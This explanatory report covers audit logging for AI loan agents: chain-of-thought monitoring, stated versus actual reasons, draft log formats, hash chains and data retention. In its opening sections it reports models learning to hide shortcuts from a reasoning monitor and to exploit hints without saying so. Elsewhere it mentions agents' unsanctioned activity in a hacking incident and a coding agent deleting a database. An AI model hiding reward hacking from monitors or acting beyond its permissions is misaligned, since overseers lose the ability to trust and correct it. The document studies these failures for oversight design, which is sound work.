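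Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run that was not part of any model Google released. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

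Someone who searched the reasoning for admitted shortcuts would therefore have missed about one in nine shortcuts at the start and more than one in three at the end. Someone who only counted the admissions could have concluded that the model was behaving better. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change, although the evidence comes from one small experiment.

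OpenAI made a similar mistake with models it did release. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argued that OpenAI's tests could miss serious damage. For example, a model might mention a harmful goal in only 0.1% of the affected attempts and learn from the penalty to stop mentioning it. OpenAI's staff thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

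Training can also make reasoning more informative. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues taught a model to acknowledge hints, then trained it on tasks that rewarded following misleading ones. Afterwards, 6% of its answers exploited a hint without mentioning it, compared with 88% for a model trained without the first step. How informative a reason field is therefore depends partly on how the provider trained the model, which is another reason to record the exact model version.

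A bank doesn't train the model behind its loan agent, but it could cause a similar problem with an instruction. If the bank used the system prompt to stop the agent from mentioning an applicant's neighbourhood in its reasons, the log would omit the neighbourhood even if it still affected the recommendation. Similarly, if managers criticised every note that said "I followed the software", officers might stop writing it but continue to follow the software.

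### Full reasoning and summaries

Some of these experiments depend on reading everything the model wrote before its answer, but many providers return only a summary of that reasoning or none of it. In *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that Google had replaced Gemini's detailed reasoning with a summary. Customers could get the original only as an encrypted "thought signature", which they could store but not read.

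Davies and Bearman say companies withhold the full text because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. They recommend giving qualified outsiders access, which would help researchers test a model in general but wouldn't put the reasoning for a particular loan in the bank's file.

Suppose the agent's full reasoning was: "The report lists a debt of $4,200. The status column is hard to read. A colleague's comment says this looks like a refusal. I will treat the debt as unpaid." The summary might be, "Checked the credit report and treated a debt of $4,200 as unpaid." This is accurate, but it omits what an investigator would most want to know, which is that the agent had doubts about the debt and had read a colleague's comment.

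A summary also makes omissions harder to interpret. If it doesn't mention the comment, either the model never wrote about it or the summary left it out, and only the full reasoning would show which. The provider could also change how it writes summaries, and the bank's reason fields would then look different even though the agent was working as before.

The reasons given in a final answer are no substitute for the full reasoning text. Young searched for words that acknowledged a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the full reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young infers that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. The counts don't establish that, because an answer is usually shorter and leaves out many things. Either way, an audit trail that logged only the answers would have lost most of the acknowledgements.

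The bank should therefore save the most complete text the provider returns and note whether it is a summary. It should also keep any encrypted block, since the provider might later decrypt it, either voluntarily or under a court order. The amount of reasoning also depends on a setting. Google Cloud lists low, medium and high levels for Gemini 4 Argon, with medium as the default, so an explanation may be brief because of the setting rather than because the case was easy.

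### The case for keeping the reason field

One argument for keeping stated reasons is that they expose mistakes. If the agent wrote "unpaid debt of $4,200" and the credit report lists the debt as settled, an investigator can find the error in a minute. This works even if the sentence leaves out other things that influenced the agent.

Incomplete reasoning can also reveal misconduct, because a model that mentions only some of its shortcuts still gives an investigator somewhere to start. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught their unsanctioned activity in a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, if the monitor had been running.

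Recording a reason at the time of the decision also commits the decision-maker to one account. If the bank recorded debt as its reason in March and its lawyers cite low income in November, the applicant can ask why the reason changed. Without the March entry, the bank could wait until she complained and then pick whichever justification in her file was easiest to defend.

The applicant may benefit most from a stated reason, because a refusal without one gives her little to contest. Van Terheyden could challenge the weak reason that Cigna's second doctor gave him, whatever had really led the doctor to refuse. An organisation that gives a reason should have to defend it, even if something else led to the decision.

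### The case against treating it as the cause

The experiments support using the reason field more narrowly than many companies do. A reason can be true, relevant and sincere without having determined the choice, as with the students who said Tide was the best-known detergent.

In lending, the mistake would matter most where discrimination is possible. Suppose a loan officer refuses two applicants, citing their large debts, but regularly approves people with the same debts from a wealthier neighbourhood. Both notes are accurate, but the pattern isn't visible in either file. She may not know about it, so asking her might not reveal it. An investigator would have to compare many files to find it, as in the Apple Card inquiry.

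Investigators who treat the stated reason as the cause may also stop looking too early. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", which doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix. If the bank accepted "unpaid debt" as the whole cause of a wrong refusal, it might correct one credit report and never find the comment that had influenced the agent.

A model's reasoning has one advantage over an explanation written later. It comes before the answer and can help produce it, because the model's later words depend on its earlier ones. Young describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. Sometimes it did, but the effect varied considerably between tasks. An explanation the agent gives an investigator in November can't have influenced its recommendation of refusal in March.

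### Labelling the field and testing what it contains

The label should describe the text and leave the cause open. "Stated reasoning" does this, whereas "basis for decision" or "how the model decided" promises more than the text can prove. Each entry should also note:

- who or what wrote the text, including whether the agent drafted a note that the officer signed
- whether it is full reasoning, a provider's summary, the reasons in the answer or a reply to a later question
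- when it was written, and whether that was before or after the decision
- whether the writer chose the wording freely or picked it from a menu.

The menu matters because an officer who has to choose between "debt", "income" and "credit history" can't record that she relied on the agent.

Most of the other fields can then test part of the explanation. For the refused loan, an investigator could compare them like this:

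| Statement | Field that can test it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "The applicant has an unpaid debt" | Credit report as the agent received it | The report lists the debt as settled |
| "I calculated repayments against income" | Tool calls | No call to the repayment calculator, and no working in the full reasoning |
| "The debt exceeds the policy's limit" | Edition of the lending policy | The limit in force in March was higher |
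| "I considered only debt and income" | Full session context | A colleague's comment recommended refusal; this raises a doubt but doesn't settle it |
| "I read the file and agree" (officer) | Documents opened, with times | She opened only the summary |
| "The debt was the deciding factor" | Reruns with the debt changed | The agent still recommends refusal |

The last row needs an experiment. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and reports that models' explanations of their own behavior do help. For example, if the debt was decisive, the agent should usually recommend approval when the debt is removed.

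To test this, the bank would run the original case 100 times, then change the debt to "settled" and run it another 100 times with everything else the same. Suppose the agent recommended refusal in 97 of the first 100 runs. If the number fell to 12 after the change, the stated reason would fit the agent's behaviour well. If it fell only to 95, the debt can hardly have been decisive, and the bank could then rerun the case without the colleague's comment. The bank needs the full context, the settings and a model version that still works to run this test. The results show how the agent tends to behave on this case, which is strong evidence about the March recommendation but not proof.

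The bank can't rerun the officer's decision. It could give the two versions of the file to two groups of her colleagues, but this would test how its officers generally decide, not how she did. Her own past decisions are more informative. If she cited debt in 30 refusals, an auditor could look for applicants she approved who had similar debts, incomes and credit histories, and check how they differed from those she refused.

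The investigator should add the result of each check beside the original statement without changing its wording. For example, the note beside "unpaid debt" might read "contradicted by the credit report received at 14:01". A statement that can't be checked against any other field should stay marked as untested, however plausible it sounds.

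## Proposed log formats, and one decision recorded in full

An investigator can test a stated reason only against fields that the bank saved at the time. With a common format, the bank would know which fields to save and an auditor could compare its records with another bank's, but nobody has finished one yet. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives programs a common way to report what they are doing, publishes *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own formats for the logs that business customers can export.

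| Format | Always recorded | Optional or separate | A person's approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | Twelve fields, including the agent, the session, the time, the action and its outcome | Model name; hashes of inputs and outputs; human override | Only as an override | Individual draft, expires 19 February 2027 |
| OpenTelemetry | The operation and the AI provider | Prompts, answers, system prompt, tool definitions | No field | In development |
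| Anthropic's audit log export | Events and identifiers | Chat content, through other exports | No field listed | In use |
| OpenAI's compliance logs | Depends on the type of log | Separate logs for chats, agents and administrators | No field listed | In use |

None of the proposed log formats has a proper place to record what happened in the loan case, where a person looked at an agent's proposal and agreed with it.

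### The IETF draft

Sharif's draft is an individual submission to the IETF, which anyone can make, and no working group has adopted it. The current version, dated August 2026, still gives that month as the start of the EU AI Act's logging duties, although the EU had postponed them in July.

One of the twelve required fields shows whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Sharif's first version, from March, lacked this field. The timing matters when an entry reads "denied", because an entry written after the action doesn't prove that anything stopped the agent beforehand. For high-risk systems, the August version requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, and expects a second entry with the result. If a coding agent deleted a database and then crashed, the first entry would remain.

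The model's name is optional, so a log could comply without it. The draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and uses hashes instead. Its example records an agent's £500 transfer in six entries. They show that the agent screened the payment against a sanctions list and approved it with a confidence of 0.97. They don't show who received the money, because the recipient is included only in a hash of the tool call's details. To identify the recipient, an investigator would have to find the payment in another system.

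The draft has an entry type for when an agent refers a decision to a person, but none for the person's answer. The closest field is "human override", which holds an identifier for the person, a reason, and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. This field does not fit a loan officer who agrees with the agent. The draft also proposes it for meeting the EU rule on naming the people who verify a face match, but that rule usually requires two people, who confirm the match rather than override it.

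Sharif recommends that the identifier be a pseudonym or a role instead of a real name. A pseudonym works as long as the bank keeps a list matching pseudonyms to real names. With only a role such as "loan officer", an investigator would not know which person to question.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end, such as a call to a model or a run of an agent. Only two fields are always required, the operation and the provider, so the record of a run could contain just "invoke_agent" and "anthropic". The software must also record the agent's name and version, the conversation's identifier and the model requested, when these are available. The conventions recommend recording the model that answered, the temperature and the number of tokens as well.

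The software records the text of prompts, answers and system prompts only if a company turns that setting on. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and answers are likely to contain personal data, and it advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be long. A bank that kept the default settings could therefore find out in November how many tokens the loan agent had used, but not what the credit report said.

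These defaults suit engineers, who mainly want to know what is slow, expensive or broken. Engineers also often keep only a sample of spans to save money, and the conventions list the fields the software needs to choose the sample. Sampling is fine for measuring average speed, but a bank that kept one span in ten would have no record of nine out of ten refusals.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* makes a similar criticism. The conventions have fields for scoring the quality of an answer, but no attribute for a human approval and no event that would show a compliance team that somebody exercised oversight. A bank can add its own field, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret it.

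The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop independently. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they had no official release as of 21 August and recommends adopting them while tracking the version. The bank should record that version too, since a field's name could change between March and November.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic export

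Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes an export that covers the past 180 days. The export identifies chats and projects but omits their titles and content, which the customer has to get through a separate data export. The log could show that an employee started a chat at 14:05, but not that she pasted an application into it.

Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes the audit log export as "significantly narrower" than the API itself, which lets a customer's own software retrieve chats and files. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a beta that adds these two agent products. Each session record includes the prompts, responses, tool calls, the user's verified identity and the time of each message. The beta excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. If some of a company's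 programmers used Claude Code through Bedrock, their sessions would be missing, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that they hadn't used it.

OpenAI offers a similar service, which it expanded in December 2025. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* describes log files that each cover a fixed period and that nobody can change afterwards. According to Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, the logs for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, include tool calls, prompts and responses. Elastic says the logs for custom agents include runs, memory use and calls to connected services.

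A transcript might still contain an approval, such as a user typing "yes, go ahead". But an investigator would have to read the conversation to find it, and an auditor could not easily count how often a reviewer had disagreed with the agent.

These exports mainly cover finished products. A bank that builds its own loan agent on a provider's API has to log the agent's inputs and outputs in its own software.

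### Permission without a record of use

Many agents reach tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which would be a convenient place to record what they do. The protocol's July 2026 release lets a company decide centrally which agents may reach which systems. But Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, criticises the protocol for having no built-in standard for tracing or logging. A company can therefore show that its loan agent was allowed to search the credit database in March, but it needs a log from the database, the MCP server or the scaffolding to show that the agent did so. Each of these logs may use a different identifier for the same request.

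OpenTelemetry is developing conventions for MCP calls, which could fill part of this gap if companies adopt them. A larger effort at the IETF has stalled. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a session to prepare a working group on linking a user's request to the chain of agents that handled it, their permissions and the resulting actions, even across organisations. The IETF declined the request in July 2026. A draft on the IETF website continues the idea, with each service passing audit trail information to the next.

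An international group that met in Singapore in May 2026 has meanwhile published consensus guidance on managing agents, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It divides the work of keeping an audit trail:

- The agent's developer builds the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls with their details, outputs and reasoning, and gives users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
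- The organisation that uses the agent protects the logs, makes them tamper-evident and monitors them.
- Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps their records consistent.

This division is useful because each company could otherwise assume that another was keeping the log. But the guidance doesn't define the log's fields, so records from different companies may be as hard to compare as those kept under the EU AI Act. Under the guidance, developers should also log how retrieved information influenced a decision. Software can record that the agent received a colleague's comment, but the experiments on stated reasons show that the agent's account of how the comment influenced it may be wrong.

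### The refused loan in two entries

No format covers the whole case, so the bank has to define part of the record. The first entry below is the agent's proposal. All the values are invented.

| Field | Value | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | LN-3107-1 | Which proposal did the officer approve? |
| Time | 12 March 2026, 14:01:05 to 14:01:49 UTC | Had the agent finished before the officer opened the case? |
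| Agent | Loan agent 3.2, run 88412, operated by the bank | Which of the many copies running that day acted? |
| Permissions | Role "loan-agent-read", owned by the lending department | Could the agent have refused the loan by itself? |
| Model | `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, as the provider reported it | Which other applicants did this version assess? |
| Instructions and settings | Prompt edition 14; temperature 0; effort high | Had anyone recently changed how the agent worked? |
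| Inputs | Application; credit report, received 14:01:14; lending policy, edition 9 | Did the report still show the old debt? |
| Session context | Full text in the encrypted store, item 7741, including a colleague's comment | What else could have influenced the agent? |
| Tool calls | One credit search; no repayment calculation | Did the agent carry out the checks it described? |
| Output | Refuse | What did the agent recommend before anyone could edit it? |
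| Stated reasoning | "Treated a debt of $4,200 as unpaid" (provider's summary, written before the recommendation) | Does the reason match the credit report and the letter? |

The second entry is the officer's approval.

| Field | Value | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | LN-3107-2, in reply to LN-3107-1 | Did she approve this proposal or a later one? |
| Reviewer | Dana Reyes, loan officer, may refuse loans of up to $50,000 | Whom can an investigator question, and did she have the authority? |
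| Time | Opened 14:02:18; decided 14:03:05 UTC | How long did she take? |
| Screen | Agent's summary, with a link to the credit report; image stored as item 7742 | Did the screen offer her the evidence? |
| Documents opened | Summary only | Did she check the credit report? |
| Action | Approved unchanged | Did she agree with the agent, correct it or overrule it? |
| Meaning of the approval | "I have read this recommendation and agree with it" | What did her click certify? |
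| Stated reasoning | "Agree, outstanding debt" (typed by her) | What reason did she give before there was a dispute? |
| Rules and software | Lending policy, edition 9; review screen 5.1 | Did the rules of that day support a refusal? |

When the woman complains in November, the investigator opens the stored credit report and finds that it lists the debt as settled on 9 January. The agent misread the report. The officer had a link to it but approved the refusal after 47 seconds without opening it. Her certification was accurate, since it covered only the recommendation. The bank had never asked her to confirm that she had checked the file, so the bank is partly at fault.

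The bank can also search for other refusals with the same model version and prompt edition. The record doesn't show whether the colleague's comment contributed to the mistake, and the bank would need reruns to test that.

The reference to LN-3107-1 in the officer's entry matters if the agent ran more than once. If it had run again at 14:02:40 and recommended approval, an investigator would need the reference to tell whether the officer had ignored the new proposal or never seen it.

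Sharif's format could hold most of the agent's entry, with "escalated" as the outcome. The officer's entry would have to go into the override field, which has no place for the documents she opened or the time she took.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

In November the bank has a reason to improve its record. If it added "credit report" to the list of documents the officer opened, it could blame her for misreading the report instead of explaining why its process let her skip it. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. Each entry gets a hash that depends on its own content and on the hash before it:

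h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Here record(i) is the content of entry number i, h(i) is its hash, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses an agreed starting value for h(0). Sharif's draft uses SHA-256, which produces a 64-character hash, and stores each hash in the following entry.

A toy hash function shows how this works. To hash an entry, the software turns it into a number, adds 7 times the previous hash and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 0. Suppose the bank later alters the second entry, changing its number from 15 to 16.

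| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent proposes refusal | 42 | 7 × 0 + 42 = 42 | 42 |
| 2. The officer approves | 15, changed to 16 | 7 × 42 + 15 = 309, so 09 | 7 × 42 + 16 = 310, so 10 |
| 3. The bank sends the letter | 63 | 7 × 9 + 63 = 126, so 26 | 7 × 10 + 63 = 133, so 33 |

If the bank changed only the second entry, an auditor who repeated the calculation would get 10 where the log has 09, and would know something was wrong from that entry onwards. The toy function is easy to cheat, because an entry with the number 115 would also give 09. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash.

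But the bank holds the whole log, so it can change the entry, replace 09 with 10 and 26 with 33, and hand over a chain with no errors. A computer can recalculate thousands of hashes in well under a second, so a hash chain alone gives little protection against the company that runs the log.

The remedy is to give a hash to somebody else. If the bank had sent the last hash, 26, to an outside auditor in March, the auditor could compare it with the hash of 33 in the rebuilt chain. The bank only has to send the most recent hash, because it depends on all the earlier entries. The auditor learns nothing about the loan from it. Sharif suggests using a timestamping service, which signs a hash together with the time, or keeping a second copy of the log that a compliance team or an outside auditor controls.

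Lodging a hash protects only the entries already in the log. If the bank sent one every night, it could still alter that day's entries unnoticed before sending it. It could send a hash after each entry, but Sharif estimates each request to a timestamping service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends sending them in batches. For a loan decision, an hourly batch would be enough, because a bank seldom knows within an hour which refusal a customer will dispute.

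Deleting entries from the end of a log also leaves a valid chain. If the bank deleted the third entry, the first two would still have the hashes 42 and 09. The auditor would notice only if the bank had lodged the hash of the third entry, or at least the number of entries.

### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Suppose the officer's manager telephoned her at 14:02 and told her to refuse every application from first-time borrowers. Or suppose the agent made a second credit search through a tool that the logging software didn't cover. In either case, the chain would be complete and correct but wouldn't include the event.

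The risk is greatest when the agent writes its own log. Sharif's draft allows this only as a weaker option and recommends that separate software, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write the entries. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) proposes that the organisation operating the log sign the entries, so that an agent cannot forge its own trail. That version of the draft expired on 27 November 2026. Both arrangements guard against a faulty or hijacked agent, but the bank could still switch off the recording if it runs the agent, the gateway and the log.

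An outside record is a better check. The credit agency keeps its own log of searches. If that log shows two searches for this applicant on 12 March and the bank's log shows one, the bank's log is missing an entry. The EU's trading rules allow the same comparison by requiring the exchange to keep a copy of each order's identifiers. Nobody outside the bank has a record of the officer's internal telephone call, so the investigator would have to ask her about it.

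### Personal data and hashes

The stored text of the loan case contains the woman's income, debts, address and credit history, and a colleague's remark about her. If the bank keeps the full text of every case, it creates a second collection of its customers' financial details, which thieves could steal and curious employees could read. But it needs some of this text to explain why it refused the loan.

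Sharif's answer is to keep only hashes in the log. The draft states that a hash of the content "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". This is true of long, unpredictable text, but someone can recover short or predictable data by guessing.

Suppose the agent looks up a credit report by Social Security number, and the log holds a hash of that number. There are at most a billion nine-digit numbers, so a computer that tries a million a second needs less than 17 minutes to hash them all and find the match. Guessing is even faster when a field has only a few possible values, such as "settled" and "unpaid".

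The usual defence is a keyed hash, which mixes a secret random value into the data before hashing it. An employee who can read the log but doesn't have the secret can't test guesses about the data. An investigator who has both the secret and the original document can still confirm that the agent received that document. The bank has to store the secret away from the log, and if it loses the secret, it can no longer check documents against the log.

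Even a keyed hash can only check a copy that somebody has kept. If the log contained only hashes and nobody had an identical copy of the credit report, an investigator could not find out what the agent had read.

### Deleting a person's data from a permanent log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. There are exceptions, including data the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, so a bank could normally keep the file on a refused loan while its legal duty lasted. After that, it would need a good reason to keep the data, but deleting an entry from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain just as tampering would.

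Sharif's draft deals with this by replacing the entry with a "tombstone". The tombstone keeps the entry's identifier, time and links, and records when and why the company deleted the content. It also keeps the hash of the original entry, so an auditor can continue checking from the next entry.

This solution has two weaknesses. A company could destroy an embarrassing entry and label it a privacy deletion. The tombstone would show that an entry had been deleted, but an auditor would need the customer's request to check the reason. The draft also recommends keeping the fingerprint, an unkeyed hash of the deleted content, as proof that the content existed. Anyone who guesses the content can use the fingerprint to confirm the guess, so the company has not really erased it.

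Companies can combine several methods:

| Method | What an investigator can still use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes only | A check on copies that other people kept | No text to read; plain hashes are open to guessing |
| Blacking out personal details before storage | Most of the text | May remove the detail that the agent misread, and prevents an exact rerun |
| Tombstones | Proof that an entry existed and when the company deleted it | The content is gone, and the stated reason may be false |
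| Separate encrypted storage | The full text, until the company destroys the key | The company controls the key and could destroy it early |

Separate encrypted storage is the best choice for decisions about people. The permanent log holds the facts in the two tables, with a keyed hash and an item number in place of each long text. The texts go into another system, where each applicant's file has its own encryption key. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys that applicant's key and the secret behind the keyed hashes. Nobody can then read the texts, even in old backups, and the chain stays intact because the log has not changed.

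For this to work, the log must contain as little personal data as possible. The quotation about the $4,200 debt should therefore also go into the encrypted store, as should the officer's note, since people write unexpected things in free text. The application number in the log still identifies the woman as long as the bank has a list linking it to her. The officer's name can be replaced with a pseudonym, with the real names on a list that only investigators can open.

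The bank should require two people to destroy a key early, and it should suspend all deletion for a case as soon as somebody complains. It should also log who reads the stored texts. Anthropic's activity feed records similar events, such as exports of the audit log and Anthropic employees' access to customer data.

Full text also takes more space than the log, but the log is small. Sharif estimates that the log for an agent producing 10,000 entries a day would take up at most 7.2 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

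### How long providers keep their copies

A company that relies on its provider's records may find that they have gone by the time somebody complains. For an event on 12 March 2026, the periods would end on these dates:

| Record | Period | Available until |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compliance logs | 30 days | 11 April 2026 |
| Anthropic's audit log export | 180 days | 8 September 2026 |
| Sharif's recommendation for high-risk systems | At least 12 months | 12 March 2027 |
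| A US lender's file on a refused loan | 25 months | About 12 April 2028 |

The woman complained in November, after both providers' retention periods had ended. Even the longer period Sharif recommends is more than a year shorter than the lender's required period. Chat content can be kept for a different length of time than the audit log. According to CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan Without Upgrading*, Anthropic keeps chat content indefinitely by default for Enterprise customers, who can choose a shorter period of at least 30 days. A company that chose 30 days to protect privacy might therefore still have an audit log entry in August for a chat it deleted in April.

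OpenAI tells customers who want to keep logs for longer to download them continuously, and warns that deleted data cannot be recovered. The download then becomes part of the audit trail, and somebody has to check that it works. If the download stopped on 1 April and nobody noticed until 15 June, OpenAI would still have the logs from 16 May onwards, but the customer would have permanently lost about six weeks of earlier logs.

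The provider's copy is also valuable because the bank, as the customer, can't alter it. Once that copy expires, only the downloaded file is left, and the bank could edit it. The bank should therefore hash each file on arrival and store the hash outside the bank while the provider still has the original for comparison.
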